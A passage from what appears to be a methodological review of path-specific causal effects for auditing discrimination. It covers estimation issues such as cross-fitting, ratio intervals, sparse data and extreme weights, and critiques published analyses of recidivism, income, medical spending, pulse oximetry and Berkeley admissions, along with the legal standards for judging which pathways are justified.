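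Mediator models become impractical when the mediator is a whole résumé, because nobody can specify the probability of every possible résumé. Ou and colleagues avoid the problem with Bayes' rule, which turns the ratio of mediator probabilities into a question about who belongs to which group:

f(m | 0, z) / f(m | 1, z) = [P(0 | m, z) / P(1 | m, z)] × [π(1 | z) / π(0 | z)].

Of the 500 qualified applicants in the sample, 300 (0.6) belong to group 0 and 200 (0.4) to group 1. The groups are equally large, so the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. An ordinary classifier can estimate the probability of belonging to each group from dozens of mediators at once.

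### Flexible models and cross-fitting

A flexible model, such as a random forest, reduces the risk of assuming the wrong relationship because it estimates the relationship's shape from the data, but its error shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. The error of a simple, correct regression shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while a flexible model's error might shrink only in proportion to n^(−1/4). For 10,000 applicants, those two quantities are 0.01 and 0.1. A plug-in estimate that uses the flexible model carries the larger error, and an interval that allows only for sampling error will be much too narrow.

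The robust estimator's bias depends on products of two models' errors. If each error is about 0.1, the product is about 0.01, which is no larger than ordinary sampling error. Ou and colleagues point out that faster convergence in one model can compensate for slower convergence in the other.

Flexible models also overfit. Imagine a forest that memorizes every applicant and predicts exactly the decision each of them received. Then yᵢ − μ(mᵢ, zᵢ) is zero for everyone, the w correction vanishes, and the estimator can no longer detect errors in the outcome model. Cross-fitting prevents this by never testing a model on the people it learned from. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, describe the steps:

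1. Divide the applicants at random into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit all the models on the other four.
3. Use those models to compute the robust estimate for the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has had its turn, and average the five estimates.

Whether flexible models help depends on the data. Ou and colleagues simulated nonlinear data with four mediators and samples of 250 to 8,000. Regressions without interactions were badly biased, whereas an ensemble of ten learning methods had little bias and reliable intervals. Boughdiri and colleagues, whose simulations had no mediators, found nearly the opposite at smaller sample sizes. In one of their settings, random forests needed more than 10,000 observations to estimate the ratio accurately. With 1,000 observations, forest-based intervals missed the true ratio too often, even in the robust version. Linear and logistic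 models did better there when combined robustly, because at least one of them was correct. An auditor with a thousand applicants should probably fit both flexible and simple models and treat a large disagreement as a warning.

### A wrong model that passes its own test

Nabi and Shpitser simulated what happens when the same faulty model both measures and removes discrimination. They generated data for 4,000 people with a randomly assigned attribute, two confounders of mediator and outcome, a yes-or-no mediator and a continuous outcome. The weighting estimator, with correct group and mediator models, gave a direct effect of 3.01, which they treated as the true value. The robust estimator gave a matching estimate even when they used a wrong outcome model.

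They then used the plug-in with an outcome model that left out most of the interactions and wrongly included a squared term. It gave 2.7, an error of about 10%, which many auditors would tolerate. The plug-in failed more seriously when they refitted the models with the plug-in effect constrained to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The result was nearly fair according to the plug-in estimate, but the robust estimator gave a direct effect of 3.07 for the same models.

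The constraint had changed how the faulty model described the data, but not the effect itself. The robust estimator's guarantee doesn't strictly cover this check, since the constraint may also have distorted the mediator model, but its estimate was still close to the true value. A vendor that reports a direct ratio near 1 after "debiasing" a model should therefore have to show the result from an estimator that does not rely on the adjusted model.

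Nabi and Shpitser describe the 3.01 as on the ratio scale, but it must be a difference. Their simulation equations imply a difference in means of about 3.06 and a ratio of about 1.55. The limits of −0.5 and 0.5 also surround 0, which is the no-effect value for a difference, rather than 1, which is the no-effect value for a ratio. The mislabelling doesn't weaken the demonstration, but it would be badly wrong to read the result as a threefold disparity.

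### Intervals for ratios

A ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so its sampling distribution is skewed, especially in small samples. Suppose an estimated ratio of hiring rates is 0.5 and its logarithm has a standard error of 0.6. An interval symmetric around 0.5 would run from −0.09 to 1.09, which includes impossible negative values. An interval computed on the log scale and converted back runs from 0.15 to 1.62. Inverting the ratio also inverts the endpoints of this interval. Ou and colleagues report intervals that are symmetric around the ratio, which makes little difference when the standard error is small.

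The delta method gets the standard error from a linear approximation to the logarithm. Let aᵢ be applicant i's term in the robust sum for the numerator and A the average of these terms, which is the estimated numerator. Let bᵢ and B be the same for the denominator. For each applicant, compute

dᵢ = aᵢ / A − bᵢ / B.

The standard error of the log ratio is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n. For the sample of 1,000 applicants this gives:

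| | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.58 | 0.47 to 0.71 |
| Direct | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.89 |
| Indirect | 0.79 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

The auditor can rule out equal treatment but can't say that the direct ratio is below 0.80.

The subtraction inside dᵢ matters because both rates in the indirect ratio, 0.22 and 0.28, come from the same 110 hires in group 1, with different weights. If chance produced a few extra hires, both rates would rise and the ratio would hardly move. An auditor who combined the two standard errors as if the rates were independent would get an interval of 0.62 to 0.99, which is far too wide.

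The bootstrap accounts for this overlap automatically. The auditor draws 1,000 applicants from the file with replacement, repeats the entire analysis, including the model fitting, and records the log ratio. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded log ratios form the interval. The bootstrap suits simple regressions but needs care with cross-fitting, because copies of one applicant can land both in the part set aside and in the parts used for fitting, which brings back the overfitting.

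### Small denominators

Small denominators make ratio estimates unstable. The variance formulas that Boughdiri and colleagues derive divide by the square of each mean, so the uncertainty grows quickly as a mean approaches zero.

If a selective employer hires 5 of 500 applicants from group 0, uncertainty about that 1% rate alone could multiply or divide the ratio by 2.4. For the employer in the running example, with 190 hires, the factor is 1.12. Collecting more applications from group 1 wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from having only five hires in group 0. The difference in rates avoids this problem, because the margin of error on the 1% is only about 0.9 percentage points.

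The simplest way to spot an unstable ratio is to count the hires behind each rate. In a bootstrap, an unstable ratio may have a long right tail or be undefined in some rounds. With five group 0 hires among 500 applicants, about 7 rounds in 1,000 would contain no hires from group 0. The robust estimator's corrections can also push an estimated rate below 0 or above 1. An auditor should check every counterfactual rate before dividing.

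### Groups that barely overlap

Now suppose 60% of group 0 but only 10 of the 500 applicants in group 1 are qualified. To match group 0's qualification rate, each of those ten must count as 0.6 / 0.02 = 30 people. Together they carry 60% of the weight, so one more hire among them would raise the nested rate by 6 percentage points. Boughdiri and colleagues left weighting out of their comparison of intervals because group probabilities near 0 or 1 had made the weighting intervals excessively long.

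The effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², is a useful summary of the weights. For group 1 it is 429 out of 500 in the original sample, but drops to 28 with only ten qualified applicants. An auditor should report the effective sample size with the largest weight, and plot the predicted probability of belonging to group 1 separately for each group. If the two plots hardly overlap, the data contain few people who are comparable across the groups.

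A plug-in regression can hide all this. If the model assumes that the employer penalizes qualified and unqualified applicants equally, it will estimate the penalty mostly from the 490 unqualified members of group 1 and apply it to the ten qualified members. The interval will look narrow, but its width depends on the assumption of equal penalties.

Capping the weights is a common remedy, but it changes the quantity being estimated. If the auditor capped the factor of 30 at 10 and rescaled the weights, the result would be the hiring rate for a pool in which a third of applicants are qualified, instead of 60%.

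Self-normalized weights are safer. When the models are right, the weights average 1 over the whole sample, so Zhang, Jung and colleagues divide each weight by the actual average to make their robust estimator more stable. In the earlier table, the wrong group model led to a weighted rate of 0.35 and weights that average 1.25. Dividing 0.35 by 1.25 gives the correct rate of 0.28. The same mistake lowers the weighted estimate of the denominator from 0.38 to 0.32, so without normalization the direct ratio would have been 1.11, suggesting favoritism toward group 1. However, normalization can't correct errors that change applicants' weights relative to one another. The auditor should record the average before dividing by it, since an average far from 1 is evidence that a model is wrong.

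### Rare categories

Detailed records cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose 5% of group 0 hold a certain license, but only one of the 500 applicants in group 1 does. That applicant counts as 25 people, so the decision on that one application changes the nested rate by 5 percentage points and the direct ratio by 0.13.

Each added variable multiplies the number of cells to estimate. An analysis with sixteen education levels, five ranges of weekly hours and two sexes has 160 combinations, and adding a mediator with ten categories would make it 1,600. When a combination is empty in one group, the observed hiring rate there is 0/0, so any estimate for it comes from smoothing or extrapolation. A table of counts by group shows where this happens. Cross-fitting makes the problem worse because all three holders of a rare license may fall into the held-out part, leaving none in the training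 data. Merging categories solves the numerical problem but is justified only if the employer treats the merged categories alike.

### Outcomes with many zeros

Some outcomes, such as pay or medical spending, are amounts that are zero for many people. Ou and colleagues analyzed 2009 survey data in which 19% of people had no medical spending and a few had very large bills. They used a two-part model, which predicts the chance of any spending and, separately, the average amount among people who spend something. Multiplying the two predictions gives the average across everyone. An ordinary regression will fit badly when a histogram of the outcome has a spike at zero and a long right tail.

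To limit the influence of the largest bills, Ou and colleagues took logarithms of the positive amounts, kept the zeros as zeros, and converted differences between the averages back into ratios. This has an awkward side effect. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a person with no spending counts as someone who spent one dollar, and the ratio depends on the currency unit. Suppose 90% of one group and 70% of another have any spending, and spenders in both groups have the same distribution of amounts, with a geometric mean of $2,000:

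| Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Average spending | 1.29 |
| Log method, amounts in dollars | 4.57 |
| Log method, amounts in thousands of dollars | 1.15 |

Only the first ratio is easy to interpret. Recomputing the result in another unit reveals the problem. If the largest bills make average spending too unstable, an auditor can report one ratio for the share of people with any spending and another for the typical amount among those with spending.

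### Software

Ou and colleagues provide an R package, flexPaths, that computes robust estimates of path-specific effects with machine-learning models. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* introduced FairMind, a web tool that is easier to use. The user assigns variables to the groups of the standard fairness model, the tool computes plug-in effects from frequencies in the data, and a language model writes up the results. However, FairMind has the weaknesses of the plug-in method, including the problem of combinations of variable values that have no data.

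FairMind also reports differences. To get a direct ratio, an auditor can divide the direct effect by the baseline rate and add 1. In the running example, this gives 1 − 0.10 / 0.38 = 0.74. The same conversion gives 0.84 for FairMind's indirect effect, but that ratio is for the other order of changes, so multiplying it by the direct ratio doesn't give the total ratio. To get the matching indirect ratio of 0.79, the auditor can divide the total ratio by the direct ratio.

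## Published ratios for recidivism, income and medical care

Researchers have estimated path-specific effects from criminal records, incomes, medical bills and intensive-care data. Their figures are hard to compare because they include odds ratios, ratios of geometric means and differences. Several also have the comparison group in the numerator, whereas the hiring ratios have it in the denominator.

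### Recidivism

Nabi and Shpitser published two early analyses with this method in 2018 to illustrate their definition of discrimination. They used simple graphs and gave no confidence intervals.

The first analysis used records that the news organization ProPublica obtained from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. The records cover more than 11,000 people whom COMPAS scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. Nabi and Shpitser kept only the Black and white defendants, and the outcome was whether a person reoffended within two years. In their graph, race affects reoffending both directly and through prior convictions, and age and gender are background variables. They assumed, for illustration, that it is fair to use prior convictions, so the contested path is the direct one, race → reoffending.

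The direct odds ratio means that if white defendants had been Black but had kept the same prior convictions, their odds of reoffending would have been 1.3 times as high. Reoffending is too common for this to approximate a ratio of probabilities. If 40% of white defendants reoffended, for example, the same odds ratio would raise the rate to 46%, a probability ratio of 1.16.

The direct-effect ratio of 1.3 covers every path from race to recorded reoffending that bypasses prior convictions, which could include unemployment or heavier policing. In the hiring example, the direct effect describes how an employer treats applicants. Here it does not measure discrimination by a court, because nobody decides whether a defendant reoffends. The ratio still matters to anyone who trains a model on these records, because the model will learn the same pattern.

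Nabi and Shpitser trained such models with a method that adds the predictions of many small decision trees and generates many candidate versions of the model. They limited the direct effect by rejecting every version whose odds ratio fell outside 0.95 to 1.05.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 67.8% |
| Direct odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 | 66.4% |
| Race left out | 64.0% |

Limiting the effect cost less accuracy than leaving out race.

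They also tried to assess COMPAS itself. Its developer, Northpointe, keeps the model secret, so they approximated it with a model that used prior convictions, age and gender to predict which defendants had high scores. They left out race because Northpointe does not use it. The direct odds ratio was 2.1, and their best guess was that Northpointe's model is "severely discriminatory".

That conclusion is stronger than the direct odds ratio of 2.1 supports. A rule that used only prior convictions, age and gender would give the same score to any two defendants who matched on all three, so its direct odds ratio would be exactly 1. The approximation fixes only the average score for each combination of those variables, so Black and white defendants with the same combination can have different scores. If race is not an input, such a difference must come from something the graph omits. COMPAS also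 uses family history and social status, which would be mediators in a fuller graph. The ratio of 2.1 suggests that the scores depend on some factor besides criminal record, age and gender that varies with race, and whether that is unfair depends on the factor.

Nabi and Shpitser do not report the overall gap. A total-effect audit would start with it, perhaps using the raw gap of 25.4 percentage points that Rho and colleagues found between the share of Black defendants and of everyone else who scored above 5. That figure includes differences due to age and prior convictions, so an auditor who accepts those differences as fair can't tell from it whether any unfair gap remains.

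### Income

The second analysis used the Adult dataset, a standard machine-learning test set with records on 48,842 people. The outcome is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Nabi and Shpitser imagined a bank that predicts income to choose loan applicants. Their graph contains sex, marital status, education, three job variables (occupation, weekly hours and type of employer), and age and nationality as background variables. They counted the direct path from sex to income as unfair, along with every path that starts sex → marital status. They accepted paths that go from sex straight to education or the job variables.

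The analysis combines the two kinds of unfair path for a technical reason. The graph allows a hidden common cause of marital status and income. To isolate the direct path, marital status would have to respond to one value of sex and income to another, and with a hidden common cause, such an effect cannot be identified from the data. This conflict is called a recanting district, an extension of the recanting witness to graphs with hidden causes. Combining the paths avoids it because marital status and income then respond to the same value of sex.

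The combined odds ratio was 3.16 with men in the numerator, or 0.32 with women in the numerator. A woman's odds of a high income would be more than three times as high if her sex were male and her marital status were what it would have been had she been a man.

The figure presumably comes from a formula that Nabi and Shpitser give for this graph. It uses logistic regression for income and linear regression for the other variables. Each unfair path contributes the product of the coefficients along its arrows, and the odds ratio is the exponential of the sum:

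- sex → income
- sex → marital status → income
- sex → marital status → education → income
- sex → marital status → job → income
- sex → marital status → education → job → income

The paths through jobs contribute one product for each of the three job variables.

This formula is valid only when the outcome is rare, and the reported accuracy suggests that high incomes were not rare. If fewer than 10% of people had high incomes, predicting a low income for everyone would be more than 90% accurate, but the full model was only 82% accurate.

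An invented population with marital status as the only mediator shows how much this matters. Being married multiplies the odds of a high income by 9, and being a man multiplies them by 1.5:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share married | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| High income among the unmarried | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| High income among the married | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| High income overall | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The formula gives 1.5 × 9^0.4 = 3.61. The exact odds ratio is 3.26, and the ratio of the two overall rates is 2.3. The formula's error here is much smaller than the gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of rates.

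Rarity wouldn't remove all of the error. If all the odds in the table were a hundred times smaller, the exact odds ratio would be 3.35, while the formula would give 3.61. The remaining error arises because the formula also assumes that each mediator varies continuously around its average, like a test score, whereas people are either married or not. The formula can also underestimate the ratio. With such rare incomes, if 10% of women and 50% of men were married, it would still give 3.61, but the exact figure would be 4.16. Occupation fits a linear model even less well because its categories have no natural order. The formula also omits interactions, so marriage can't affect men's and women's incomes differently. The 3.16 is reasonable evidence of a large effect but a poor estimate of its size. An auditor today should calculate the two counterfactual rates directly and divide them.

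When Nabi and Shpitser constrained the effect to between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Much of that loss may come from how they made the predictions. The full model used everything in a person's record, but the constrained model used only sex, age and nationality and averaged over the rest. It therefore ignored each person's education and job, even though the analysis treated some of the paths through them as fair. Chiappa and Gillam's objection to discarding individual information fully applies here. A model that left out only sex kept 82% accuracy, but it could still use marital status.

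A total-effect audit would have compared how often men and women have high incomes. That comparison includes the paths through education and work that the bank may consider legitimate, and it would not have shown that marital status was a problem.

### Medical spending

The medical-spending study first appeared as *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures Using Causal Path-Specific Effects* (Ou, He and colleagues, 2025). The researchers revised it substantially in May 2026. It uses the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which records what Americans and their insurers pay for care, for 2009 and 2016. Ou (2025), in a master's thesis with the same title, gives the raw figures for 2009:

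| | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 9,963 | 3,971 | 1,469 | 5,413 |
| Median spending | $1,675 | $758 | $540 | $283 |
| Had any spending | 89.0% | 79.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| Uninsured | 11.8% | 18.5% | 14.0% | 38.5% |

The graph adjusts for age, sex and region. Its four groups of mediators are, in order, socioeconomic status, insurance, health behaviors (smoking and exercise) and health status. Each group can affect all the later ones.

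The 2025 version described its results as path-specific effects of race. The revision describes them as the results of shifting the distribution of a mediator, which avoids having to imagine a change of race. For socioeconomic status, the shifted average for Black respondents is

Σ E[Y | Black, s, i, b, h, x] × P(s | White, x) × P(i | Black, s, x) × P(b | Black, s, i, x) × P(h | Black, s, i, b, x) × P(x),

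where Y is the logarithm of spending (or zero for people without any), s, i, b and h are the four mediator groups in order, and x stands for age, sex and region. Only the factor for s comes from white respondents. Black respondents get white respondents' distribution of socioeconomic status, and their insurance, behaviors and health then follow the patterns of Black respondents with that status.

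An appendix shows that the same expression gives the path-specific effect under the usual assumptions, including cross-world independence. The calculation is therefore the same under the new framing, but the numbers are interpreted as describing shifted distributions, which doesn't require cross-world independence. Predicting what would happen if a government raised incomes still requires assuming that no hidden factor affects both income and spending.

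Ou and colleagues put white respondents in the numerator. Their revised estimates for 2009 are:

| Component | White vs. Black | White vs. Asian | White vs. Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 1.045 | 1.010 | 1.207 |
| Insurance | 1.011 | 1.085 | 1.265 |
| Health behaviors | 0.984 | 0.996 | 1.031 |
| Health status | 1.014 | 1.355 | 1.274 |
| Remaining difference | 1.772 | 2.316 | 2.071 |
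| Total | 1.901 | 2.893 | 3.705 |

With Black respondents in the numerator, the total for the first column is 0.53. The components don't multiply to the total because each one starts from the disadvantaged group's actual situation and changes one thing.

A total-effect audit would have reported only the bottom row, where the three gaps look like one problem that varies only in size. The components suggest different problems. Giving Hispanic respondents white respondents' insurance coverage would raise their spending by 26.5% on this measure, but the same change would raise Black respondents' spending by about 1%, which is within the margin of error. Almost all of the gap between Black and white respondents lies in the remaining difference. Ou and colleagues suggest that this difference might reflect bias among doctors or hardship in childhood. They also found that it shrank when they added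 satisfaction with care as a fifth mediator, in an analysis limited to people who had seen a doctor. The 1.772 is better read as "unexplained" than as "discrimination".

The path through health status is the hardest to judge. If white respondents spend more because they are sicker, most people would consider that part of the gap justified. But the survey counts conditions that people know they have. Ou and colleagues note that white respondents may get more diagnoses because they have better access to screening, so some of the apparent difference in need may be a difference in access.

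The main estimates don't support the revision's summary, which calls socioeconomic status the dominant contributor among the mediators. In 2009 it was the largest mediator component in only one of the six group comparisons, white versus Black. It looks dominant in a second analysis, in which the researchers change the mediators one after another so that the components multiply to the total. In that analysis, the component for socioeconomic status includes all of its interactions with the other mediators, just as the component for the second change includes the interaction in the hiring example.

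The estimates also changed considerably between versions. Ou and colleagues presented these earlier figures for 2009 in slides from May 2025:

| | May 2025 (95% interval) | May 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status, White vs. Black | 1.114 (1.054–1.173) | 1.045 (1.006–1.085) |
| Socioeconomic status, White vs. Hispanic | 1.450 (1.344–1.557) | 1.207 (1.145–1.269) |
| Socioeconomic status, Black vs. Asian | 0.835 (0.721–0.949) | 1.064 (0.940–1.189) |
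| Total, White vs. Black | 2.138 (1.894–2.382) | 1.901 (1.680–2.122) |

In the second row the intervals don't overlap, and in the third the effect changes direction. The revision counts employment as part of socioeconomic status, which the thesis did not. But the total effect doesn't depend on how the researchers define the mediators, so the sample, the adjustment for background variables or the fitted models must have changed too. A 95% interval doesn't account for these choices. An auditor who relied on the 1.450 would have greatly overstated the role of socioeconomic status.

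### What the spending ratios measure

It is tempting to read the total of 1.901 as "white respondents spent 90% more". Ou and colleagues encourage this by interpreting a ratio of 1.20 as 20% higher typical spending. But each figure is a ratio of *scaled* geometric means, the log method that treats zero spending as one dollar. The raw figures show how much this can matter here. Suppose Black and white respondents who had any spending spent the same amounts, with a geometric mean of $2,000. The only difference would then be that 89.0% of white and 79.8% of Black respondents had any spending. Average spending would differ by a ratio of 1.12, but the ratio of scaled geometric means would be

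2,000^(0.890 − 0.798) = 2.01.

This is larger than the published total. The published ratios show which components are distinguishable from 1, but their sizes don't translate simply into amounts of money.

Ou and colleagues also estimated differences in ordinary average spending, and some results changed direction. Asian respondents had higher spending than Hispanic respondents on the geometric scale but lower spending on average. The researchers prefer the geometric scale because a few very large bills can dominate an average, which is a good reason if the question is about a typical patient. But an insurer or a health department has to pay the large bills too, so the ordinary average is the right measure for a question about budgets, even if the estimate is less precise.

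Between 2009 and 2016, the share of Asian respondents without insurance fell from 14.0% to 5.5%, almost the same share as among white respondents. The insurance component of the disparity between these groups fell from 1.085 to 1.003. The Affordable Care Act, which expanded coverage from 2014, probably contributed, although comparing two separate surveys can't prove it. For Hispanic respondents, 25.4% of whom were still uninsured in 2016, the insurance component changed little, from 1.265 to 1.245.

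### Oxygen readings in intensive care

A pulse oximeter is a clip-on sensor that estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood carries. It tends to overestimate oxygen in patients with dark skin, so a dangerously low level can look safe. Zhang, Jung and colleagues asked whether this affects invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. Their 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS used two datasets: eICU, with 37,222 admissions to hospitals across the United States, and MIMIC-IV, with 4,897 admissions to one hospital in Boston.

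Their graph treats age, sex and earlier illness as confounders. It has two groups of mediators: W, which contains laboratory results and vital signs, and V, which contains the oximeter reading, a more accurate measurement from arterial blood, and the difference between them. W can affect V. The contested path is race → V → ventilation, and its effect is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, V(0, W(1)))],

where 1 means Black and 0 means white. In the second term, patients have the laboratory results and treatment they would have as Black patients, but the oxygen measurements they would have as white patients with those results.

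The results are differences, not ratios:

| Effect through oxygen measurements | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation rate | −0.21 percentage points | −0.46 percentage points |
| Duration of ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

The path has little effect on whether Black patients get ventilation, but it lengthens the time they spend on it, especially in Boston. Converting these differences to ratios would require the underlying averages. For example, if ventilation lasted 100 hours on average for Black patients, the 7.4-hour difference would correspond to a ratio of 100 / 92.6 = 1.08, but if it lasted 50 hours, the ratio would be 1.17.

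A total-effect audit would have reported that Black patients got ventilation less often than comparable white patients. Most of that effect ran through the mediators as a whole, but the oxygen path contributed little, although someone who knew about the faulty sensors might well have blamed them. Zhang, Jung and colleagues also show that if an analyst leaves out W, as an earlier study of oxygen treatment did, the effect through oxygen measurements can look larger than it is or even change direction.

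The small average effect on ventilation rates also hides differences between patients. In eICU, the path raised the ventilation rate for Black patients whose oximeter readings were 85% or below and overstated their oxygen. It lowered the rate for those with readings between 85% and 90% that were 10 to 20 points too high. In both datasets, ventilation lasted longer for Black patients with readings of 90% to 95% that were 10 to 20 points too high, an error that hides dangerously low oxygen.

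There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, V includes the accurate blood measurement, so the path carries any real difference in patients' oxygen levels as well as the sensor's error. Second, as Zhang, Jung and colleagues acknowledge, the effect isn't identifiable if a hidden factor affects both W and V. Severe illness could easily affect both, and the data record its severity at admission only through summary scores.

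Third, the published intervals look too narrow. For the ventilation rate in eICU, the interval is −0.23 to −0.19, a margin of 0.02 percentage points. If 30% of patients got ventilation, even the simple rate among all 37,222 admissions would have a margin of about 0.5 points. The effect is a difference between two closely related averages, and such a difference can be more precise than either average, but probably not by that much. The researchers averaged their estimates over 500 bootstrap rounds. If the intervals reflect the precision of that average instead of the spread of the estimates across rounds, the correct intervals would be about 22 times as wide (the square root of 500), and all four effects in the table would be compatible with zero.

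## Deciding which pathways are justified

These ratios can support a finding of unfairness only after someone decides which pathways are unfair. That decision is an input to the calculation, and no formula can supply it. In the recidivism analysis, Nabi and Shpitser assumed that prior convictions are a fair basis for prediction. If they had assumed the opposite, they would have calculated a different unfair effect from the same records and graph.

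### One gap, several verdicts

The size of the unjustified disparity can depend heavily on which pathways are listed as justified. In a variant of the running example, an employer also looks at applicants' addresses and dislikes certain neighborhoods. As before, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 are qualified. The disliked neighborhoods are home to 20% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, and these shares are the same among qualified and unqualified applicants. Among group 0 applicants from elsewhere, the employer hires 50% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified. It hires people from the disliked neighborhoods at 80% of the rate of otherwise similar applicants, and members of group 1 at 90% of the rate of otherwise similar members of group 0.

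Each path contributes one factor to the ratio of hiring rates:

- Direct: 0.90
- Qualification: (0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.20) / (0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.20) = 0.32 / 0.38 = 0.842
- Address: (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.86 / 0.96 = 0.896

The employer hires 36.5% of group 0 and 24.8% of group 1, and the total ratio is 0.90 × 0.842 × 0.896 = 0.68. All the penalties are proportional, so the order of the changes doesn't matter here. To get the unjustified part of the ratio, the auditor multiplies the factors for the unjustified paths:

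| Paths that count as justified | Unjustified ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
| Address | 0.76 |
| Qualification | 0.81 |
| Qualification and address | 0.90 |

Removing the unjustified part would mean about 28 more hires per 1,000 applicants from group 1 if both qualification and address are justified, and about 60 more if only qualification is, even though the employer's behavior is the same in both cases.

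*On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) discusses a similar graph, in which applicants' political beliefs affect hiring through their home address and their community service. It calls address a proxy, because an employer can't justify rejecting people for where they live, and community service an explaining variable, because it indicates suitability for the job. These labels are a sensible default, but the right label for a variable can depend on the job. For example, an ambulance service that needs on-call staff to arrive within fifteen minutes has a good reason to ask how far away applicants live.

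### Job-relatedness and business necessity

Nabi and Shpitser give the example of physical fitness tests, which may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting. Suppose 80% of men and 48% of women pass a test, and a builder and an accounting firm each hire only half of the men and half of the women who pass. The ratio for the path from sex through the test to hiring is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60 at both. The builder may have a defense and the accounting firm almost certainly doesn't, because the work is different, but the hiring records don't describe the work. Even the builder has to defend the pass mark. If the job never involves lifting more than 25 kilograms, a test that requires lifting 50 excludes women for no good reason.

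Since 1991, Title VII has set out the steps of a disparate-impact case:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative practice that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

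If the plaintiff shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice.

Path-specific effects are most useful at step 1. Someone challenging the use of addresses could cite the factor of 0.896, which is the practice's own contribution to the gap. At step 2, the employer needs different evidence, such as records showing that people from those neighborhoods arrive late more often. At step 3, the plaintiff might reply that the employer could ask applicants whether they can work the required shifts. A defensible path can therefore become indefensible once a better way of choosing people is available.

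The plaintiff wins by showing that a less discriminatory practice would work equally well. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, reverse this by describing the plaintiff as having to show that no such practice exists. They also mention that some European Court of Justice rulings have accepted a sufficient loss of accuracy as a reason to keep a practice.

Business necessity is no defense against a claim of intentional discrimination. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but none for race. The direct path therefore almost always counts as unjustified, provided it reflects how the employer treats people and not a legitimate factor missing from the data. Opinions differ even about the direct path. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* gives the example of a college that might want to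 consider race directly, as affirmative action, while blocking its influence through culturally biased tests. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023.

### Choice and earlier injustice at Berkeley

Other grounds for judging whether a path is justified have little to do with the job, such as whether people chose the mediator for themselves and whether earlier injustice shaped it. The standard example of a dispute over both grounds is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley.

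*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reports that Berkeley admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants in autumn 1973, a female-to-male ratio of 0.78. In 1975 the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the decisions by department. They found that few departments showed a significant gap, and about as many appeared to favor women as men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Bickel and his colleagues concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination.

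Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Ratio (women / men) | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 1.32 | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 1.08 | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 0.92 | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 1.06 | 375 | 417 |
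| E | 24% | 28% | 0.86 | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 1.17 | 341 | 373 |

When Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants, the average admission rate is 39% for men and 43% for women.

The table is also enough to compute path ratios if department is the only mediator and nothing confounds it. The total ratio for these six departments is 0.68. Women's admission rate would have been 51% if they had applied to the same departments as men, and men's would have been 30% if they had applied to the same departments as women.

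| Order of changes | Direct ratio | Ratio through department |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment, then department | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| Department, then treatment | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The 1.16 comes mostly from department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men but received few applications from them. The second row uses the departments women actually applied to, as the legal test would, and shows no direct effect. The whole disadvantage is mediated by department, so the judgment of Berkeley depends on whether that path is justified.

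The argument for calling the path through department choice justified is that the applicants chose their departments and the committees didn't. Chiappa and Isaac accept this as a view of the college's responsibility, but they describe two situations in which the path would be unfair. Society may have discouraged women from applying to certain departments, or the college may have lowered admission rates in departments that women preferred. The figures in the table are consistent with either situation. Auditors should also name the body they are judging before they classify the path, because an admissions committee can be blameless while the university gives too few places to the subjects women choose, and both can be blameless while schools steer girls away from mathematics.

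Choice is a weak reason to treat a pathway as justified when people base their choices on the unfair treatment they expect. If women avoided a department because it had a reputation for rejecting them, that reputation would make its admission figures look fair.

Judging paths by whether they carry earlier injustice has the opposite weakness, because it rules out almost every path. Qualifications depend on schools, and schools on neighborhoods and parents' incomes. The admissions graph that Nilforoshan and colleagues use allows a finer distinction. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both a student's preparation and the student's standardized test score. A college might accept the influence of race through preparation but reject its influence on the test score through coaching. The graph separates these two influences, but the college sees only the score, which mixes them.

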